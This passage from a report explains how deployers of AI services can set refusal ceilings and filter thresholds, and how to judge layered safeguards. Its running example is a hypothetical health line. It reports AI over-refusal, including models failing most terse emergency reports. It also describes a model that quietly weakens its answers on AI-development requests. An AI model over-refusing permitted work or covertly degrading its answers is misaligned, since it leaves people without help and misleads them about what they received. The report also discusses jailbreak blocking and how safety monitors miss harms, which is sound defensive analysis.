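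The deployer can also make refusals less dangerous. Adding the emergency number to a bare "I can't help with that" may be enough to get the user to hospital. On its consumer service, Anthropic displays a banner with crisis helplines when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts. If a similar message reduced the health line's chance of harm from 1% to 0.2%, the ceiling would rise to 5%. To justify the higher ceiling, the deployer would need evidence that users act on the message.

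### A ceiling for ordinary questions

The other 1,990,000 conversations a year are about things like colds, rashes and repeat prescriptions. If a refusal in one of these has a one in a million chance of causing serious harm, refusing all of them would cause about two serious harms a year. A limit of one a year would therefore allow the service to refuse half of all ordinary questions, which would make it nearly useless even though it met its harm target. Ordinary questions need a ceiling based on the help people lose when the service refuses to answer.

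NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators* sets a ceiling of this kind for NHS 111, where no more than 3% of calls should be abandoned. NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) counts 613,700 abandoned calls in the year to March 2026, or about 3%. The figure rose to 4.6% in June (NHS England, 2026).

The deployer could base the health line's ceiling on what happens to the people it turns away. If they would phone a nurse, and the nurses can take 20,000 extra calls a year, the ceiling is 20,000 / 1,990,000, or about 1%. The deployer shouldn't just copy NHS England's 3%, which would mean refusing nearly 60,000 ordinary questions a year. NHS England doesn't show how it arrived at 3%, and a caller who gives up waiting can ring back later, while a user whose question triggers a filter may be refused every time.

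### What an average hides

Suppose the deployer sets a single ceiling of 1% for all conversations and reports the results below. The figures are invented.

| | Conversations | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Ordinary questions | 1,990,000 | 9,200 | 0.46% |
| All | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

The overall rate is half the ceiling, but the service refuses emergencies eight times as often as it should, which would cause about eight serious harms a year. If it refused every emergency and answered everything else, its overall rate would still be only 0.5%. This pattern is quite likely because people in an emergency use words such as "overdose" and "bleeding" that filters associate with harm.

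NHS 111 can't sort its abandoned calls by subject. NHS England calls them an "unquantifiable clinical risk", since nobody finds out what the caller needed. The deployer of a text service usually has the message that led to the refusal, so it can sort refusals by subject and check each group against its own ceiling.

Even a separate rate for emergencies may be too broad. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tests language models as emergency dispatchers in a simulation where they can send public alerts, dispatch responders, search citizens' records or pass a case to a human. Of its 190 scenarios, 40 are genuine emergencies drawn from emergency call transcripts and messages about disasters. The others are ambiguous reports or attacks that try to mislead the model. A model "over-refuses" an emergency if it neither takes the right kind of action nor escalates the case adequately, so the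 measure includes inaction as well as explicit refusals.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model tested on all 40 emergencies, over-refused 37.5% of them. It over-refused 18% of the explicit call transcripts and 83% of the terse disaster reports, which is consistent with 5 failures in 28 transcripts and 10 in 12 reports. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly 8% to 36% and 55% to 95%), but they don't overlap. The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of transcripts and reports. If four in five emergencies had been terse reports, the model would have over-refused about 70%.

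Yusuf and colleagues conclude that the form of a message matters more than the danger it describes. That may be partly right, but a short report can leave out details that any dispatcher would want, and the benchmark doesn't show how people would have handled the same reports. The model is also no longer current. The result is still a warning for the health line, since someone struggling to breathe is unlikely to write a full paragraph. The deployer should measure refusals separately for short messages.

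In the same tests, the researchers also gave the models a general instruction to be careful, telling them not to act when in doubt and to escalate instead. Over-refusal rose to 65% for Haiku and to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, although each of these two models faced only eight or nine emergencies. The success rate of attacks fell by at most 3.7 percentage points.

Some of the over-refusal came from the content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform, which hosted GPT-5. The filter blocked some messages about genuine emergencies and returned an error code before the model ran. A deployer's software should show the emergency number when it receives this error.

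### What over-refusal test sets measure

Researchers have built several public test sets to find needless refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 in each of ten types. Examples include questions about where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. The set also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

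The models tested are now old, but the results show how much refusals can vary by type of prompt. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts (6.4%). Thirteen of the 16 asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. GPT-4 fully refused no prompts in seven of the ten types. The researchers chose to weight the ten types equally in the 6.4% average, but no service receives a tenth of its requests about the private details of fictional characters.

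*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each as five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark also includes about 1,000 especially hard prompts, which several leading models had refused.

They took this approach because random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals. The method makes the test efficient, but the refusal rate on the test is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary traffic. Claude Opus 5, for instance, declined 6.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts in Jordan's tests but only 0.09% of the benign prompts in Anthropic's.

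The deployer can again estimate a traffic rate by weighting the refusal rate for each type of question by that type's share of traffic. Suppose a model refuses 20% of questions that look alarming and 0.01% of all others. If 0.5% of the health line's ordinary questions look alarming, the model refuses about 0.11% of ordinary questions there. At a drugs charity where half of the questions look alarming, the same model refuses about 10%.

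Some of the refusals in a test may also be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of their prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard set. They selected those prompts because models had refused them, and models presumably refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones.

A low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement either. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. The model that best separated benign requests from risky ones ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Among three versions of Claude Opus, the one that refused most was the worst at telling the two apart, because a stricter policy made it refuse more benign requests but no more risky ones.

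Public test sets also become easier over time. Jordan found in August 2026 that current models refuse very few prompts in the older ones. A deployer can build a more useful set from its own logs by taking legitimate messages the service refused and writing a harmful counterpart to each. For the health line, a parent's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler could be paired with one from someone who wants to poison a child. If a new version answers the first and refuses the second, it has removed a needless refusal without simply becoming more permissive.

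## Choosing the blocking threshold

Most filters give each request or answer a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the deployer picks the blocking threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. The deployer therefore has to meet its ceilings on both harmful output and over-refusal with a single threshold.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured this trade-off on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their filter, Jev, outputs a probability in response to a developer's question, here the probability that a prompt is harmful. They used the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, plus 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, which other researchers built to study attacks on models.

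| Blocking threshold | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.51 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.765 to 0.51 stopped about 16 more harmful prompts and refused 15 more safe ones. The middle column counts replies that reached the user, whether or not they did harm. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's replies to harmful prompts and found six to be safe.

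The choice of test prompts can hide the trade-off. At a threshold of 0.50, the service answered 0.4% of the AdvBench prompts but 7.5% of XSTest's unsafe ones. Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold would catch them. A deployer that tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

### The cost rule

One way to choose the threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, C_miss the cost of answering a harmful request, and C_refusal the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Answering has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_refusal. Blocking is cheaper when:

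*p* > C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_miss)

If missing a harm is as bad as refusing needlessly, the deployer should block when the probability of harm is above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the deployer should block when that probability is above 1%.

The threshold depends on how much extra harm each error causes compared with the right decision. For example, a filter on the health line could check answers to emergencies before the user receives them. Here *p* is now the probability that the answer is bad. We assumed in the previous sections that a bad answer has a 5% chance of causing serious harm and a refusal has a 1% chance. Sending a bad answer instead of blocking it therefore adds 4 percentage points of risk, and blocking a good answer adds 1 point. The blocking threshold for *p* is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

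A safer refusal lowers the threshold. If including the emergency number cut the refusal's risk to 0.2%, blocking a good answer would add 0.2 percentage points of risk, and allowing a bad one would add 4.8. The filter should then block any answer with more than a 4% chance of being bad.

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the requests with a score of 0.2 really are harmful. A filter can be very good at ranking requests from safest to most dangerous and still give poorly calibrated scores. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a filter's scores are correct on one mix of requests, the deployer can convert them to another:

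odds of harm in real traffic = odds on the test set × (base-rate odds in real traffic / base-rate odds on the test set)

On a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. In a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the base-rate odds are 1 to 999, so the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A deployer that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a refusal should let that request through.

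The conversion assumes that harmful and legitimate requests each look the same in the test set as in real traffic. Legitimate requests in real traffic are usually less alarming than those in test sets, so a high score may be stronger evidence of harm than the formula suggests. The deployer can check by having staff label a random sample of real requests from each range of scores.

### Ceilings instead of costs

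A deployer that can't agree on how to weigh the two kinds of error can set a ceiling on one and minimise the other. Cognetti and Krishnamachari set a 4% ceiling on refusals of safe prompts, which gave a threshold of 0.765 and a harmful-answer rate of 4.6%. A 10% ceiling gave a threshold of 0.51. This approach doesn't need calibrated scores, because the deployer only has to count the errors at each threshold on labelled requests.

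A threshold that keeps refusals under a ceiling on the tuning data may exceed it on other data. In another test, the researchers chose a threshold on 60% of the prompts, again with a 10% ceiling on refusals, and tried it on the rest. The system refused 14% of the safe prompts in the second group. That group had only about 100 safe prompts, so the difference could be chance, but it is a good reason to aim somewhat below the ceiling.

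The two approaches work best together. A deployer can use the ceilings to rule out some thresholds and the cost rule to choose among the rest, much as HSE uses upper limits to rule out some risks and the ALARP principle to govern the others. Without the ceilings, the deployer could justify refusing 8% of emergencies if that prevented enough harm elsewhere, even though this would be intolerable for the people refused. The cost rule is still needed because the ceilings give no reason to improve a service that already meets them.

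### The judgment inside a balanced score

Developers often choose the threshold that gets the best score on a labelled test set. A popular score is F1, which for harmful prompts is:

F1 = 2 × harmful prompts blocked / (2 × harmful prompts blocked + safe prompts blocked + harmful prompts missed)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 score for harmful prompts with the F1 score for safe prompts. In the Jev study, the service with a single filter reached its best macro-F1, 0.948, at a threshold of 0.74. When the researchers scored only how well Jev identified harmful prompts, the best threshold was 0.60.

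Near the peak macro-F1 in this study, one more needless refusal lowers the score by about as much as one more harmful answer. A deployer that adopts the 0.74 threshold because it has the best score is implicitly treating the two errors as about equally bad, at least on this test set.

In real traffic, the same threshold implies a very different weighting of the two errors. One needless refusal is 0.4% of the 250 safe prompts, and one harmful answer is 0.14% of the 720 harmful ones. At those rates, a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful would produce about 4,000 needless refusals and 1.4 harmful answers. If real requests scored like the test prompts, a deployer that kept the threshold at 0.74 would be treating a harmful answer as more than 2,500 times as bad as a needless refusal. The real ratio would probably be lower, since most legitimate requests are easier to recognise than XSTest's,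 but the deployer would not know what ratio it had chosen.

### A million requests

The number of people affected is easier to judge than a score. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. If its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones, it stops 950 harmful requests, misses 50 and blocks 9,990 legitimate ones. The table compares this threshold with a higher and a lower one, all with invented error rates.

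| Threshold | Harmful caught | Legitimate blocked | Harmful stopped | Harmful missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Low | 98% | 3% | 980 | 20 | 29,970 |

At the low threshold, the filter blocks about 31 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops, but the ratio is much higher for the requests added by moving there from the middle threshold. That move stops only 30 more harmful requests and blocks 19,980 more legitimate ones, or 666 for each additional harmful request stopped. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one blocks only 60 more for each. A deployer that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a refusal should therefore choose the middle threshold, and one that considers it 1,000 times as bad should choose the low one. This comparison is the cost rule in another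 form, and it doesn't need calibrated scores.

No threshold works if the service may miss at most 30 harmful requests in the million and refuse at most 1% of legitimate ones. At the middle threshold, the service misses 50 harmful requests. At any higher threshold it misses at least as many, and at any lower one it refuses more than 1% of legitimate requests.

### When no threshold is good enough

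The deployer can also combine the middle and low thresholds by blocking every request that scores above the middle one and having staff review those that score between the two. In the example, 20,010 requests fall between them, 30 of which are harmful. If staff judged them all correctly, the service would miss 20 harmful requests and refuse 1% of legitimate ones, which meets both ceilings. At three minutes each, the reviews would take about 1,000 hours. The service would also need enough staff to answer quickly, because a long wait can be as dangerous as a refusal for someone with chest pain.

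Asking a clarifying question does less harm than blocking the request. If a parent asks the health line how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, the model can ask whether the child has swallowed any, and give the emergency number in the same message in case the answer is yes. Questions help with ambiguous wording but not with users who lie. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, so a system should not allow anything dangerous based only on the user's word.

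The deployer can verify the identity of people who have a legitimate need for risky material, which changes the base rate of harmful requests. If one request in 100,000 from verified pharmacists is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 from the public, the odds that a request with a given score is harmful are about a hundredth as high. This justifies a much higher threshold, even if the deployer gives the same weight to missed harms and wrongly blocked requests as it does for the public. The deployer then has to guard against stolen and shared accounts.

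A service can let the model answer a doubtful request, then check the answer before sending it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried this with prompts that scored between 0.3 and 0.9. The check allowed the question "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59 as a prompt, because the answer scored only 0.03. But overall, the service answered 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of safe ones. A single threshold of 0.765 gave the same refusal rate and answered only 4.6% of harmful prompts. Tuning all the thresholds together reduced the share of harmful prompts answered to 3.9%, but the researchers found no benefit from the extra check on prompts they hadn't used for tuning.

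Sending doubtful requests to a less capable model makes sense when the danger comes from the model's capability. A weaker model may be unable to help someone design a virus, but it is more likely to get a dose wrong, so this option could make the health line more dangerous. Narrowing the service is often the simplest choice for deployers such as the shop. It can decline all questions about medicines without much inconvenience to its customers, provided it still tells people in an emergency to call an ambulance.

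### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic combined several of these options when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told users about the switch. A few vetted organisations received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

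Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Still, fewer than 5% of all sessions in the company's early data switched to Opus, because most had nothing to do with the blocked subjects.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere. Legitimate and dangerous research can also look alike, and skilled attackers exploit this ambiguity. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain this was enough. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

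Under the cost rule, Anthropic judged C_miss to be potentially catastrophic and reduced C_refusal by offering a substitute answer from Opus, both of which lower the threshold. The argument is persuasive for someone who asks Fable a school biology question, which Opus can answer well, but weaker for a professional biologist, who may need the ability that Opus lacks. An executive told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to go to Opus over time.

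Users soon found how broad the filter was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test with 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
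| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions concerned natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions when the tester asked it directly. Fifteen questions are too few to estimate precise rates, but they show that the filter was not distinguishing schoolwork from dangerous research.

Professional testers had similar results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, but lowered its score on the firm's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A customer who looked at only the index would not have known that the model was almost unusable for some sciences.

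Researchers and developers objected most strongly to restrictions they couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over a paragraph in Fable's 319-page safety document, which disclosed that the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Users may rely on a deliberately weakened answer instead of looking elsewhere, as they could after an open refusal. Deployers should therefore count hidden downgrades as over-refusals, and they need the provider's help to find them.

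Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model. When it returned, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak, a technique for getting round safeguards, in over 99% of cases. That jailbreak had prompted US export controls.

The main change for biology came on 7 August. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% across its products. Users could now ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

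Anthropic also changed its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 in September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. Anthropic had also enrolled the first participants in a verification programme that gives life scientists access to Mythos 5.1, and expected to open enrolment more widely soon. But the founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, that the interventions were part of the reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude.

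Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that most applications send flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the verification programmes for both fields were recently expanded.

When Anthropic announced the August and September changes, it did not report how they affected the rate of missed harm. In August it wrote that it had verified the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research with both good and dangerous uses, but it gave no miss rate. The 99% figure from July applies to one technique for getting around the cybersecurity safeguards.

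This omission matters because a better classifier can reduce fallbacks by 85% without letting more harmful requests through, while a more permissive boundary can achieve the same reduction only by letting more through. Anthropic says it retrained the classifier and also allowed requests it had previously blocked as a safety margin, but outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The company may have good reasons not to tell attackers how often its filters fail, but it could share the figures in confidence with deployers or an independent auditor.

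### Thresholds set by the provider

A deployer that builds on a provider's model usually inherits the provider's threshold. It can add stricter filters but can't loosen the provider's. If the provider's filter wrongly blocks 2% of the health line's ordinary questions and the deployer's ceiling is 1%, the deployer can't fix this by changing its own filters. It has to obtain verified access, send those questions to another model from the start, or change provider.

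The provider may also have chosen its threshold for a different harm. Anthropic's biology filter is meant to prevent biological weapons, and its designers accepted many needless refusals for that purpose. For a health line, wrong doses and missed heart attacks are much greater concerns, and such a filter isn't designed to prevent them. The health line could therefore get most of the needless refusals and still need a separate safeguard against its main hazards.

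What happens after a block can depend on the deployer's settings. When Fable 5 launched, the API, which developers use to build services, refused flagged requests unless the developer had enabled the substitute model. API customers still have to configure this themselves with Fable 5.2. If a health line overlooked the setting, its users would get no answer to flagged requests, whereas Anthropic's own app would give them one from Opus. If the line enabled it, a large share of its answers might come from Opus, so the deployer would have to test that model as well.

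Providers can also change the threshold at any time. Fable's safeguards changed in July, August and September 2026, so an over-refusal rate that a deployer measured in June would have greatly overstated the rate by autumn, while the rate of harmful answers might have risen. Anthropic measured an 85% reduction in over-refusals on its own products, but people ask a different mix of questions there, so the deployer could not simply apply that reduction to its June figure. The deployer should ask for a contract that requires notice of such changes, and keep a fixed set of its own legitimate and harmful requests to rerun after each change.

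## Dividing the target among the model, filters and human reviewers

The health line's limit of 0.2%, which follows from the board's tolerance of one serious harm a year, applies to the whole service, so no single component has to meet it alone. If the model gives a bad answer in 5% of emergencies, a filter that checks answers before users see them has to catch most of those:

share of bad answers the filter may miss = target / model's failure rate = 0.2% / 5% = 4%

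Of 10,000 emergencies a year, the model would mishandle 500. The filter would catch 480 of the bad answers, and 20 would reach users.

The deployer can divide the target in other ways. If a better system prompt halves the model's failure rate to 2.5%, the filter can miss 8% of failures and still meet the target. Two filters that each miss 20% would do as well as one that misses 4%, provided they fail independently.

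The deployer also has to decide what the user sees when the filter catches a bad answer. If the filter blocks all 480 without replacing them, the service refuses 4.8% of emergencies. If each refusal has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, as assumed earlier, these refusals would cause almost five serious harms a year, compared with one from the 20 bad answers that get through. The filter should instead replace the bad answer with a message telling the user to seek urgent care, which is the right answer in an emergency.

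The layers' rates of needless refusal roughly add up, whereas their miss rates multiply together. With a 1% ceiling on refusals of ordinary questions, the health line might allow 0.2% for the provider's filter, 0.3% for the model and 0.5% for its own filter. If the provider's filter refuses 0.8%, the model and the health line's filter have to share the remaining 0.2%.

### Common-cause failure

Multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's miss rate is valid only if the filter catches this model's bad answers as well as it catches bad answers in general, and it may not. If a user describes a heart attack as heartburn that came on while they were climbing the stairs, the model may talk about indigestion, and a filter built on a similar model may miss the mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, where one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

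Suppose such a cause defeats both the model and the filter in 0.5% of emergencies. The model then fails for other reasons in 4.5%, and the filter misses 4% of those failures:

total failure rate = 0.5% + (4.5% × 4%) ≈ 0.7%

This is over three times the target. Improving the filter on the other failures wouldn't be enough, because 0.5% would remain even if it caught all of them. The deployer has to make the shared cause rarer, for instance by adding a check that works differently.

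The simplest model of common-cause failure uses one number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. For two identical safeguards that each fail with probability *p*:

chance that both fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If two shut-off valves each fail once in 100 demands and fail independently, both fail about once in 10,000 demands. If β is 5%, both fail about once in 1,700 demands, and if β is 12%, about once in 800. In the health line example, a tenth of the model's failures have a shared cause, so β is 10% when calculated from the model's failures.

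Even in industry, engineers have tended to assume too low a value for β, the share of failures that have a common cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommended a β of 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas detectors and 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5%, 7% and 5% in an industry handbook published two years earlier. The rates varied greatly between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment. These figures don't apply to language models, but they are a reason to distrust any β that nobody has measured.

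Two safeguards can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose a tenth of users describe their emergency so vaguely that the model fails 41% of the time and the filter misses 31% of bad answers. For everyone else, both figures are 1%. The model's average failure rate is still 5%, and the filter still misses 4% of bad answers in a test that gives every emergency equal weight. But the service fails in about 1.3% of emergencies, over six times the target, because most of the model's bad answers are responses to vague descriptions, which the filter also handles badly.

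The deployer can avoid most of this problem by testing the filter on bad answers that its own model gave to real users. In the last example, the filter would miss about 26% of those answers. Multiplying 5% by 26% gives the correct total, because the 26% already accounts for the hard cases.

### Rules and judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards for AI agents fail together. These safeguards check each action, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. One was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

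| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected to be missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rules and the judge missed about as many actions together as the multiplication predicts. The two judges missed nearly five times as many.

Yang converted such results into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well:

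equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all) / ln(average share missed by each)

The average here is the geometric mean. Two judges that always missed the same actions would count as one layer, and two independent judges would count as two. On a strict count, which treats sending an action to a human as a miss, any two judges amounted to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four amounted to 1.65. The rules plus one judge amounted to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, pairing it with any of the other judges gave only about 1.3 layers.

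The health line could therefore gain more from a simple rule than from a second language model. For example, a rule could search the user's message for phrases such as "chest pain" and check that the answer includes the emergency number. It would miss unusual descriptions, but a language model should recognize some of those.

Yang found no clear correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but a formal test did not establish that they fail independently, partly because the sample was too small. Developers had also tuned or patched the rules using two of the three collections of actions. On the third, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 46 of the 87 actions they should have blocked. On another team's collection of 558 risky commands, where every safeguard missed most cases, the failures of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence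 and independence. Nobody in the study adapted their actions to get past the safeguards, as a real attacker would.

A safeguard's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added to the others. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth. But with any group of three judges, the new rules caught none of the actions that both the judges and the old rules had missed.

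A deployer should also record which model actually does the checking. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but the older Opus 4.8 handled 50 of the 112 batches, and for 36 of these the only sign was a field in the log. If a similar substitution happened on the health line, a model could check its own answers without anyone noticing.

### Catching what the model already refuses

Blocking a harmful request does little good if the model would have refused it anyway, so the value of a filter that checks requests depends on how well it catches the harmful requests the model would answer.

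*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests, each worded three ways. Four monitors read the text of the request, and three used the internal activity of Gemma-4-31B, the model they were protecting. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Karne also sent each request to the model eight times and counted the request as answered if the model complied at least once.

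In the wording that the model answered most often, the text monitors were between 1.1 and 6.4 times as likely to flag a request that the model refused as one that it answered. One of them, Qwen3Guard, flagged 40% of requests in that wording but only 26% of the 340 that the model answered. A deployer that used the 40% figure in its multiplication would overestimate the protection. The usual measure of how well a monitor separates harmful from harmless requests didn't reveal the problem, since most of the monitors scored well on it.

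The monitors also tended to miss the same requests. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same request more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Training can reduce the gap. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. On new requests that the model answered, the filter's catch rate rose from 24% to 89%, but its false alarm rate on XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 0.4% to 9.4%. A further training change halved the false alarm rate with little effect on the catch rate. All the requests were single messages in English, so a deployer whose users write in other languages or hold long conversations would need its own test.

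Published results can give a filter credit for the model's refusals. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted a filter's refusals separately from those of the model behind it, using 100 prompts for each combination of model and test condition. The filter's share was 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99%, depending on what the researchers gave it to read. For the 99% result, they gave it information that no filter in a real service would have.

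Anyone who runs the service can easily tell filter blocks from model refusals, because a blocked request gets a fixed message instead of an answer from the model. The deployer can count those messages in its logs. The count shows how many requests the filter stopped, but not how many of them the model would have refused anyway. To estimate that, the deployer can send a sample of the blocked requests to the model in a test environment, as Karne did, and see how many it answers.

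This matters most when the deployer changes models. If the old model produced most of the refusals, a more permissive replacement could let through many harmful requests even though the filter hasn't changed.

### Any filter or agreement

A deployer using several filters has to decide how many must flag a message before the service blocks it. As with the two shut-off valves described earlier, letting either one act alone makes the protection more reliable but mistaken shutdowns more frequent. Requiring both valves to close would make mistaken shutdowns rare, but a single stuck valve would then defeat the protection.

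The next table applies the same reasoning to filters that each miss 10% of harmful messages, block 1% of legitimate ones, and fail independently.

| The service blocks when | Harmful messages missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single filter objects | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two filters objects | 1% | 2% |
| Both of two filters object | 19% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three filters object | 2.8% | 0.03% |

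Requiring two of three filters to agree improves on a single filter in both respects, but shared causes reduce the benefit. Ye shows that when two or more devices must agree, almost all the remaining spurious trips come from common causes, so the rate is roughly β times the rate for one device. If a tenth of each filter's false alarms had a common cause, the two-of-three arrangement would block about 0.12% of legitimate messages, four times the figure in the table.

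A fair comparison between combined monitors and a single one also has to account for the extra false alarms that combining them causes. When Karne counted a request as caught if either of two monitors flagged it, the best pair let through 108 of 344 requests that the model had refused in one wording but answered in another. The best single monitor let through 153, but it flagged only 1% of ordinary prompts, while the pair flagged 1.8%. With its threshold lowered to flag the same 1.8%, the single monitor let through 116, only eight more than the pair. When every combination was limited to flagging 1% of ordinary prompts, no pair combined this way beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together did worse, letting through 184.

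Combined safeguards can refuse many more harmless prompts than their separate results suggest. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. Any layer could block a message on its own, and some layers changed how the model generated its answer. The paper compared the combined system's refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to harmful ones, with estimates from testing each layer separately.

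| How the researchers obtained the figure | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Most cautious layer on its own | 39% |
| Prompts refused by at least one layer when tested separately | 60% |
| Estimate if the layers' refusals were independent | 81% |
| All seven layers running together | 83% |

The combined service refused 23 prompts that no layer had refused on its own, in addition to the 60% a deployer might have expected after allowing for prompts that more than one layer refused. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a second set, taken from OR-Bench. Both sets contain prompts that look suspicious, so refusals in ordinary traffic should be much rarer.

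The best layer, a separate classifier, reduced the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer from 74% to 3% on its own, but it also refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers lowered the harmful share only to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than tripled the refusals of harmless prompts. Without the classifier, the other six let through 57% of attempts, more than the 47% expected from their separate results. A newer model with better filters would probably do far better, but the deployer should still test the complete service before adding or removing a layer.

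### How much credit a human reviewer deserves

People can form a layer too. In a LOPA calculation, the chance that an operator makes an error on a given occasion replaces a valve's probability of failure on demand. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes how HSE judges claims about operator reliability. IEC 61511 lets companies claim less than a tenfold reduction in risk from a plant's ordinary control system, which includes the routine actions of its operators, so the calculation has to assume that this layer fails at least one time in ten.

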